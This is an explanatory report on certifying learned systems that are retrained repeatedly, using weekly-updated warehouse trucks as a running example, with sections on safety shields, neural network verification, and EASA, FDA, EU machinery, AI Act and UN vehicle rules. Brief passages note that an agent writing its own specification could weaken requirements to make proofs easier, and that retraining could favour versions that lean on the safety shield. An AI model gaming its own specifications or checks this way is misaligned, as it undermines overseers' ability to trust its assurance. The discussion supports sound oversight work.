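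Recalibrating after a detector update takes a large set of labelled images, but not always a new one. The taxiing task has 16 states and 16 possible outputs, so there are 256 probabilities to bound. If a particular error never occurs in the calibration data, a developer needs about 9,200 labelled images per state, or 148,000 in total, to show that its probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence that all 256 bounds hold. The developer can test the next version of the detector on the same images, as long as the images remain held out and no drift alarm indicates that conditions have changed.

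The company could avoid most of this work by giving the shield its own detector, which retraining never changes.

### Accept, ask again or hand over

A system that is unsure can also collect more evidence or refuse to answer. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent that uses three motion sensors to recognise what logistics workers are doing. For every two-second window of data, the agent accepts the result, requests one sensor's data again, or hands the decision to a higher-level controller.

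The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. This loss is the estimated probability of an error (the risk) for accepting, 0.30 for handing over, and 0.10 plus the expected remaining risk for requesting new data. If the risk is 0.5 and new data from the trunk sensor should reduce it by 0.35, a request has an expected loss of 0.25, so the agent requests the data. If the data should reduce the risk by only 0.1, a request has an expected loss of 0.5, so the agent hands over.

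Guo and colleagues tested the agent on two people whose data they had not used in development, with a simulated sensor fault in every window. When the agent accepted every result, 33.0% were wrong. When it could choose among the three actions, 13.8% of the results it accepted were wrong. It accepted 33.6% of windows, made a request for 8.9% and handed over 57.5%. A plain confidence threshold did nearly as well, with 14.7% of accepted results wrong, so most of the benefit came from refusing doubtful cases and little from choosing the right sensor.

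The worst cases are again worse than the average. Every result the agent accepted was wrong when the worker was standing still, and 78% were wrong when the worker was handling goods at a low level. After a request, the agent also releases its answer without checking the risk again.

The recognition model stayed frozen, and the simulated faults had the same types and strengths as those in development. Retraining the model would change how its confidence relates to its errors, so the developer would have to refit the risk estimates.

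### What a proof about a neural network covers

A developer can try to prove properties of the network itself instead of restraining it from outside. A verification program receives the network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

A typical property starts from one correctly classified image and lets each colour value rise or fall by one step out of 255. The program has to prove that the label never changes. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the property covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, far too many to test individually.

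Many programs work with ranges instead. If one input to a neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and the neuron subtracts the second from the first, the result must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The programs carry such ranges through the network. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again. The number of cases can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

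*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks on which teams compared their verification programs in July 2026. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Several image classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network has 138 million, but the competition included only 18 problems on it. The vision transformers, a more modern design, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

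Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that the methods handle only networks of modest size, while perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* is more optimistic about the networks in typical control and perception tasks, but advises against trying to verify a whole foundation model. It recommends instead proving properties of the parts around the model, such as the interface that passes its outputs to the planner.

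Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on how a computer runs the network. A certificate based on such a proof should therefore specify the hardware and software as well as the weights.

### Why "this is a pedestrian" has no complete specification

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Proving that a detector outputs "pedestrian" for every image that contains a pedestrian would therefore require a formula that defines those images. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector.

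Published specifications show the same gap. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a controller that always predicts a right turn "if the input image indicates a *RIGHT* turn", but the network is supposed to judge what the image indicates. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that, in practice, developers resort to verifying small regions around the training images. If a fleet labels its own data, a proof about those regions could show only that the detector reliably repeats a wrong label.

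The list of things to specify also keeps growing. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a new concept, such as a gripper dropping an object, may require a new perception module before anyone can write a rule about it.

AI systems now write machine-checked mathematical proofs that run to millions of lines. They also help to build the tools. The program that came second in the 2026 competition was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, according to its developers. If proofs become easy to produce, a fleet's operator could attach a new one to every weekly version, and the main difficulty would shift from proving properties to specifying them.

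A mathematical conjecture usually has a short, exact statement, and a checker can confirm a proof no matter who wrote it. Most of what matters about a pedestrian detector can't be stated so exactly. Even when a property can be, it may be false. If a slightly darker image makes the network miss a person, no prover can show that it doesn't, and the developer has to change the network.

AI can also propose specifications, but a plausible specification may still be wrong. An agent that writes its own specification could make the proof easier by setting weaker requirements. People outside the improvement loop should therefore approve the specification, just as they should control the acceptance test.

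The practical way around the problem is to specify a simpler rule, such as "Stop for any solid object within stopping distance," which doesn't require defining a person. Engineers can relate this rule to the sensor's geometry and the brakes, as Bansal and colleagues do. However, the truck will also stop for an empty cardboard box.

### Does a strict shield make the system useless?

Some experimental results support this objection. The shield based on prediction sets reduced failures to 12.5% mainly by blocking the aircraft, and only 2% of runs finished safely. In a simulated refuelling task, a version of the interval shield that needed less computation avoided every failure by blocking every run. With a much simpler shield, which used only the latest observation, about 97% of runs in that task finished safely and roughly 3% failed.

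How much a shield hinders the system depends mostly on how much the sensors reveal. Scarbro and Mangal tested shields on balancing a pole on a cart, where each observation almost identifies the true state. With every shield that could run, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely and none got stuck. Improving the sensors may therefore help a shielded system more than improving the shield.

It also depends on whether stopping is safe. A truck that stops in an aisle is a nuisance, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Each of the 200 trucks meets people about 500 times a day. If the shield stopped a truck unnecessarily in 1% of those encounters, the truck would make five unnecessary stops a day, which a warehouse could probably accept. Guo and colleagues' agent handed over at a rate of 57.5%, which would mean almost 290 stops a day. But their agent had a faulty sensor in every window, so a truck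 with working sensors should stop much less often.

Self-improvement can reduce these drawbacks without weakening the shield. For example, the learner can learn to avoid a full stop by slowing down before a blind corner. Bansal and colleagues also let the shield report what it rejects, so that the learner can propose another action before the brake takes over.

But the learner may come to depend on the shield. If a faster truck scores better and the shield prevents most collisions, retraining may favour versions that approach people at full speed and rely on the shield to stop them. Each intervention is another chance for the shield to fail. An assessor should ask how many times the shield intervened for each version, because a rise could mean that the fleet is becoming less safe even if it has no collisions.

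## Do present rules let a certified system keep learning?

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have so far accepted only models that stay fixed in service. The European Union's new machinery law lets a machine keep learning within limits, once an outside body has assessed it. The rules for road vehicles vary by country. In the United States, a manufacturer can install a new driving model without prior approval and is responsible for it afterwards, while in Europe an authority may have to approve it first.

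The warehouse trucks' weekly update is a milder case than learning on board. The trucks only record data, and a computer elsewhere retrains the detector. Each version then stays fixed for seven days, so a ban on learning in service doesn't rule out these updates. But most regimes still expect a fresh check of every version that could affect safety, and the check usually takes longer than a week.

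### What EASA has put in writing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act while a person oversees and can override them, and Level 3 systems decide and act with a person at a distance or with nobody involved. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) covers offline learning, in which the model is "'frozen' at the time of approval", but not online learning, which continues during operation.

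This guidance is a concept paper and becomes binding only when EASA applies it to a particular project. For example, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant who wants to install a neural network to show compliance with every applicable objective in the previous edition of the guidance.

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications it wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide on the drone website 120magl, the draft does not cover online learning systems, systems whose failure could be catastrophic, or AI verification tools that no person independently checks.

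EASA says in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers may still improve a model, but they have to train it offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented change.

The draft is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported later that year that EASA had not yet responded to them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the expected date for a second proposal, which is meant to adapt the general rules to each branch of aviation.

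In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. The agency's announcement lists three additions: reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit rules and facts, and Level 3 systems. None of them amounts to learning in service. For example, a developer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before putting it on an aircraft.

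Two other ideas in the new edition could help a developer who updates often. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. It also describes a reward for systems that demonstrably make flying safer, which would let their developers work to an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A shadow run would protect warehouse staff from the risk of an untested version, but it would not shorten the 30 days each version needs to encounter enough people.

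### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aviation engineers normally develop software along a V, working down from requirements to code, then back up through tests that compare the code with the requirements. One standard measure of this testing is coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage fails for a neural network because every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

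EASA's answer is learning assurance. The term covers all the planned steps by which a developer shows that errors in the learning process have come to light and been corrected, so that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with new data. These steps add a second V to the first, which gives a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain.
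2. They collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the model and document the whole pipeline, so that an auditor can trace any version back to its data.
4. They verify the model on independent data and state how much worse it might do on data it has never seen.
5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
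6. They test the finished component within the whole system, against the requirements from step 1.

The statement in step 4 is a generalisation bound. A textbook version, for a model tested on n independent cases, is:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ at 5% and 3 million test cases, the last term is about 0.0007, or 700 misses in a million. The zero-failure bound used for the trucks is far tighter, but it applies only when the test has no misses. EASA acknowledges that it does not yet have accepted methods for some of its harder objectives at the highest levels of criticality. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that tests alone cannot meet the objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. Researchers have therefore turned to formal proof. Reluplex, an early solver, checked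 ten properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

With weekly updates, steps 2 to 6 would recur every week, and step 1 would recur whenever conditions changed, as when the company opened its cold store. Step 1 can be detailed. When Werner and colleagues applied their method to a collision-avoidance system, it produced a finer description of the operating conditions than earlier work had for the same use.

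A program could do much of this, such as logging where each label came from, converting the model and running the tests, but the program itself would then need assessing. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is dependable) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The tool needs qualification if people rely on its output unchecked in safety work. The trucks' labelling software and automatic acceptance test are both tools of this kind, so the company would have to qualify them or have people check everything they produce.

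### How much may depend on a learned component

Aviation's five hazard classes correspond to assurance levels, from A for catastrophic effects to E for no effect. At present, the restriction on which levels are permitted is a tighter limit than the ban on online learning.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | EASA's 2024 guidance | Draft industry standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted yet | Not covered |
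| B | Hazardous | Not accepted yet | Not covered |
| C | Major | Supervised learning only | Covered |
| D | Minor | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Covered |

The standard in the last column is ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the US are writing together. It would describe how companies can meet objectives like EASA's, and both regulators take part in the committee. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, expected the first release in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and shows a meeting on 7 December.

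Rules for learning in service will take even longer. In 2021 the committee decided not to consider online learning until the standard was out, according to GlobalSpec's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), so work on it is unlikely to start before 2027. The committee also plans to publish a gap analysis for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027. This will identify what the standard lacks for that technique, and someone will then have to write the missing parts.

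### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA's first approvals cover only "learned" AI, not "learning" AI that keeps changing in use. The FAA has no general rules for either kind, so it agrees with each applicant on the evidence needed and sets this out in an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. The company used a compact neural network instead of a calculation that needed more computing power to recommend cruising altitudes. It deliberately chose a level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted this as a way to show compliance. The network got no easier treatment for being a small part of a larger system.

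The FAA also thinks the committee writing the draft standard concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. For each deployed model, the FAA wants evidence on precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

This disagreement matters for an improvement loop because a regulator that approved the process could in principle examine the trucks' pipeline once and then trust the versions it produces, whereas approval of the deployed model requires the company to produce all of that evidence every week. EASA's process-based approach is not much more lenient in practice, since it also centres on a fixed model under strict version control.

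### Where an aviation regulator would stop the update

The closest aviation equivalent to the trucks would be a camera system, retrained every week, that stops a taxiing aircraft for people on the ground. It would fail certification even without the retraining, because a miss could kill somebody, which normally puts the function at level A or B. Adding a fixed shield might not help, since regulators don't lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system.

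If the system only warns the pilot and qualifies for level C, its first version could go through the W-shaped process. Every later version would be a change to an approved design, and European rules divide such changes into minor and major. An approved design organisation can sign off minor changes itself, while major ones go to EASA. A change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Proving this for a retrained detector would take about as much evidence as approving it afresh, so the update would have to wait for EASA's approval.

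EASA attributes its caution to unintended behaviour, performance that varies over time, and inputs from outside the intended domain. It also wants changes to leave a trail that auditors and accident investigators can follow. If an agent altered itself in flight, the version that caused an accident might no longer exist when investigators arrived.

Bezzecchi and colleagues worry mainly that European and American regulators will demand different evidence, so companies will have to certify everything twice. They warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They do not ask for systems to be allowed to learn in service. Weekly updates would make the problem much worse, since companies would have to repeat the duplicated work for every version.

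On the other side of the debate, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that people must keep sole authority over decisions. It also wants manufacturers to use data from pilots only with the pilots' collective consent and only for the system originally certified. Under those terms, manufacturers would need that consent before collecting any cockpit recordings for a system to learn from.

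### Machinery: "self-evolving behaviour"

The warehouse trucks themselves would fall under machinery law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers most machines with powered moving parts, except aircraft, road vehicles and some other types. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive.

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists the products that always need an outside assessment. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but then only those systems need the assessment. A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, so stopping for people clearly qualifies.

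The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check products. Manufacturers of less risky machines can often declare compliance themselves by following official standards. A notified body must assess anything in Part A, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm.

The law's criteria for Part A explain much of the concern. A product belongs there if it poses a serious inherent risk and, for instance, no suitable standards exist or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. Machines that learn meet both conditions.

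Unlike EASA's draft, the regulation plainly expects some machines to go on changing after their sale. Annex III sets the conditions:

- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
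- The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must last a year. A log of safety software versions must last five.

In its risk assessment, the manufacturer also has to cover hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. For the trucks, this would include hazards from next month's detector as well as today's. The engineers can't list the errors a future detector will make, so they can only describe the limits it must stay within. Those limits are easier to describe for a truck's movement space than for its ability to recognise a crouching worker.

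### Does a locked model "evolve"?

Article 3 of the regulation defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving behaviour", so people could dispute whether the phrase covers detectors that a manufacturer trains once and then locks.

On the narrow reading, a locked model is outside Part A because its behaviour does not evolve after the sale. The reference to a "learning phase" in Annex III also suggests that the legislators had in mind machines that adapt during use. On the broad reading, Part A covers the model because the decisive phrase is "using machine learning approaches". The model's behaviour evolved during training without anyone specifying it, and the usual reasons for outside scrutiny, such as opacity and dependence on data, apply equally to a locked network.

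The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but under it a manufacturer could avoid the mandatory assessment by locking a poor detector. The broad reading closes that gap, but it also sends almost every camera-based safety system to a notified body.

The Commission's guide to the regulation might settle the matter in practice, but it will not be binding. A subgroup is working on AI for the guide. At the same meeting, member states warned in an argument over seat belts that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide said. That would also apply to the term "self-evolving".

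This dispute does little to help the weekly-retrained trucks. Their detector changes in response to data the fleet records, and no person approves the result. A lawyer could argue that the truck does not evolve "itself" because the pipeline changes the model from outside, but this defence seems weak when the pipeline runs unattended.

### A weekly update under machinery law

The regulation's strict duties for anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine are less of an obstacle than they seem. The European Parliament and Council define such a modification as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and the trucks' manufacturer plans its updates. The change must also create a hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires new guards or protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A version that fails to detect more people raises the risk,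 but it isn't a substantial modification unless it requires one of these remedies.

The notified body's certificate is the main obstacle to continued learning. In the usual procedure, the notified body examines one type of machine, and the manufacturer must report any change that may affect compliance and obtain an addition to the certificate. If the system produced a new detector every week, each one could affect compliance. The notified body would then have to examine 52 versions a year, and whenever a new one arrived, the previous four would not yet have the 30 days of evidence they need.

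Under another legal procedure, called full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. This is closer to judging the improvement loop. As long as the procedures stay the same, a new version would not automatically need a new certificate. The manufacturer would still have to ensure that each version meets every safety requirement, and the notified body would need some basis for deciding that an automatic pipeline is good enough.

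The European Commission told a meeting in April 2026 that it had nearly finished reviewing around 670 existing standards and would identify where they fall short of new requirements such as AI safety. Participants were concerned that standards covered AI and cybersecurity only partly and that guidance was still pending. Manufacturers and others had asked for more time on the cybersecurity rules, but the Commission did not expect a delay. Makers of machines that are already certified can get a supplementary certificate that covers only the AI requirements, so the machines don't have to be examined again for the other requirements.

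The trucks' design could also change the answer. If a fixed radar brake performs the safety function and the learned detector only makes the ride smoother, the detector may not be "ensuring safety functions", and the company could retrain it much more freely. But the company would have to show that the trucks are safe enough with the brake alone, which would probably mean slower trucks and more unnecessary stops.

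### Road vehicles under UN rules

Many countries, including those in the EU, require approval for each type of road vehicle before anyone may sell it, and they base much of this approval on regulations agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. It does not treat machine learning separately, so new network weights count as ordinary software.

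The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. It must then work out and record whether each update affects any system that an authority has approved. It can install an update that has no such effect without asking the authority, but it must get an extension or a new approval before releasing one that would alter the approved characteristics.

The manufacturer first judges whether an update affects the approved driving function, and the authority can audit that judgement later. This is easy for a corrected map symbol, but an effect is nearly impossible to rule out for a retrained perception model, because nobody can predict how thousands of changed weights will affect driving. A careful company would therefore return to the authority with each retrained version, while a less careful one might decide that a model with better test scores doesn't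 affect the approved function and release it.

Regulation No. 156 also requires a vehicle to restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails. This protects against an interrupted download, but not against a model that installs correctly and then misses pedestrians, which the vehicle has no way to detect.

The new UN regulation on automated driving, which the forum approved in June 2026, will add to these duties. Under the 1958 treaty that governs it, countries have six months from formal notification to object, so it cannot take effect before late December 2026. January 2027 is more likely, since UN regulations approved in June 2020 took effect the following January. The new regulation requires a safety case and monitoring in service, and both would have to be updated for each release.

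Tesla's first approval from the Dutch authority took more than 18 months. An extension for one changed component should be much quicker, but a driverless taxi whose detector was updated weekly would need 52 extensions a year. The authority also requires monthly reports from Tesla. Similar reports for the taxi would each cover four or five versions of the detector, so a rise in incidents could be hard to trace to any one version.

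### American self-certification and recalls

US federal law would not block the same taxi's update in advance, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. States can add conditions, and some require a permit for driverless services.

The main control applies later, when a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. It must then notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. This counts as a recall even when the remedy is a software download. NHTSA can also open its own investigation, as it did over how Waymo's vehicles behaved around school buses.

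This approach lets a company correct a dangerous fault at once, without waiting for a regulator to examine the correction. But it also exposes the public to each new fault before any outside examiner sees it. It relies on somebody noticing the fault, and when a fleet labels its own recordings, there may be no record that the detector missed someone.

Frequent updates also make a recall harder to define, because a recall report has to state which vehicles have the defect. Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to a single release, and the fix reached the last affected vehicle eight weeks after the first known case. A fleet updated weekly would have installed about eight more versions by then. Some of those versions might have accidentally fixed the fault or brought it back, so the company would have to test each one to find out which vehicles to recall.

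## Can future changes be approved in advance?

A regulator can approve some future changes in advance if the developer submits a plan that describes them and specifies the tests they must pass. US law already allows this for medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception. But even devices with an approved plan generally do not change between releases. Researchers have also proposed certificates that lapse when the evidence behind them goes out of date, but most of these proposals have not been put into practice.

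### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an authorised plan needs no new application for each change the plan covers.

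The FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

- Description of modifications. The manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often updates will come. It also states whether people or software will install them.
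- Modification protocol. For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- Impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Several of the FDA's recommendations in the 2024 edition would also help the warehouse trucks. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed over many updates. The FDA also asks whether the reference labels tend to be wrong in the same cases as the device, as they are when a truck's detector labels its own recordings. If a version fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install that version.

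A plan cannot authorize a change to what a device is for, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific, testable changes. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application, and the FDA can seize devices whose manufacturers make such a change without one. Changes to the plan itself also generally need a new application. A device could therefore retrain itself under a plan but could not rewrite its own acceptance test, so a plan cannot cover full recursive self-improvement.

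One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows that even an improvement can fall outside an approved plan. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. After one retraining, the model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before offering this feature.

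In principle, a plan can cover software that installs its own updates, including software that learns continuously. The FDA says only that it will consider such plans based on the particular device's risks, and it suggests that manufacturers define "guardrails" for the range of automatic updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review, warns that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

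### An update to a lung-disease device

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised a change plan together with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers updated the software under that plan:

1. They divided their data so that no patient appeared in both the training set and the test set.
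2. They retrained and tuned the model, then evaluated it on a locked test set.
3. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears).
4. Before release, they compared results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version. The new version had to be "non-inferior", meaning that any loss had to stay within an accepted margin.

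The plan saved the developers a second application, but the update was still offline retraining, and the model was locked before and after it. The subgroup check is worth copying for the trucks, because an average can hide worse detection of crouching workers. It would be much harder to reuse the statistical methods, because a test on a few hundred patients is far too small to check a limit of one miss in a million.

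### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). About 72% of the plans reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share than Dabek's count, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Of those 28 devices, 15 were in radiology. If both counts used the same definitions, only 15 of the other 626 devices in Dabek's count would have had plans. More likely, the two teams identified devices or plans differently.

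Dabek and colleagues could not say what deters manufacturers. One possible reason is that writing a plan means settling questions the rules leave open. González and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules define what counts as better or worse performance, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance what happens if a new version does better for some patients and worse for others.

It is harder to tell whether any authorised device learns continuously in service. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as "generally locked after authorization", with any later change subject to controlled validation even if the regulator authorised it in advance. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, but neither *AEGIS* nor Eglovitch names one.

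### What the EU AI Act allows

When a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

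Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The trucks create such a feedback loop when they train on recordings of workers they missed.

Under amendments agreed in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Authorities have therefore had little occasion to decide what the exception covers.

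*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about future changes. A provider might think "weekly retraining on new recordings" is enough, while an assessor might expect limits on the data, the model and the results. The Act's concept of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

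The gap is wider for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines when a change in an agent goes beyond the adaptation its provider expected and becomes a substantial modification. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes while they run, and most of the technical standards meant to fill in the details were still confidential drafts. The paper concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the EU AI Act.

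They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This works better for office software, which makes up most of their examples, than for the trucks. A truck drives, brakes and records, so its inventory would look the same before and after a bad update. Version numbers would show when the detector changed, but not how its behaviour changed.

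### Certificates that change with the evidence

Dynamic certification would replace the single approval with a list of permitted uses and places that grows or shrinks as evidence arrives. As in drug trials, a system would start under tight control and gain wider permission in stages. Testers would first study it in a laboratory and in simulation, then look for difficult cases in real surroundings under close supervision, and finally monitor it in ordinary use. The system could also move back a stage. The trucks might have full permission in the aisles while still being at the supervised stage in the cold store.

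Approving future changes in advance is still being researched. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a six-university project, led by the University of Texas at Austin, that will explore the idea in shipboard firefighting and underwater mine countermeasures.

A continuous assurance case applies the same idea to the safety case. The developer keeps each claim linked to current evidence, so a claim loses its support when its evidence no longer applies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists certifying a system over its lifetime and combining different kinds of evidence as open research problems.

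Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes detailed rules for such a case. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the exact system it came from, a review date and a list of the components it depends on. It may also have a fixed expiry date, and permission to operate cannot outlast the evidence it relies on. When a component changes, the effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence depends on that component:

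| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the component | Component is relevant to the evidence | Component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Nothing further to do | Nothing further to do |
| Minor | The developer repeats the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Nothing further to do |
| Major | The evidence no longer counts | The developer repeats the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds |

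A new battery supplier would therefore not invalidate the trucks' camera tests. But the table works only if somebody can judge how big a change is, which is hard for a retrained detector. If the company called every weekly retraining a patch, a person would review the old test results 52 times a year and never have to repeat a test. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED does not model how small changes add up, and tells users to set their own limit. The only worked example is an invented customer-refund agent, and nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

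*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) concentrates on permission to operate. Each grant covers one robot, one type of task and one site, at an autonomy level from A0 (remote control) to A5 (fully open autonomy). The highest level a robot can reach depends on how it learns. Robots with frozen models or gated updates can reach A4, and those that learn on site can reach A3. Those that learn as a fleet can reach only A2, where a person supervises, unless each site controls its own updates. If a robot's performance falls below the required standard, its grant is suspended and it drops one level automatically.

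Much depends on the category, and the trucks could fit two. They learn from the whole fleet's recordings, which suggests A2, but every version passes a test before release, which suggests A4.

The thresholds are also too weak to rule out rare failures. For one middle category, Eide and Holt propose at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A truck working 20 hours a day would meet about 10,000 people in that time. Even if it missed none of them, this would show only that its miss rate is below about 300 in a million. Eide and Holt present their figures as proposals for testing. They publish through Wybe Labs, the company that developed two of ARC's three parts.

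| Approach | What limits or ends the permission | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan | In use; Fibresolve's developers have updated it this way |
| EU AI Act exception | A substantial change not determined in advance | In law, but the duties for high-risk systems start later |
| Dynamic certification | New evidence about a use or place | Research project |
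| R-BED | Expired or invalid evidence | Synthetic example only |
| ARC | Poor performance or a serious incident | Proposal with untested thresholds |

### A change plan for the trucks

A short plan for the warehouse trucks could combine the FDA's structure with an expiry date. It assumes an assessor has already accepted that the fixed radar brake meets the limit of one miss in a million without the detector's help. Without that assumption, weekly updates would be too frequent, because a week brings too few encounters to check a version.

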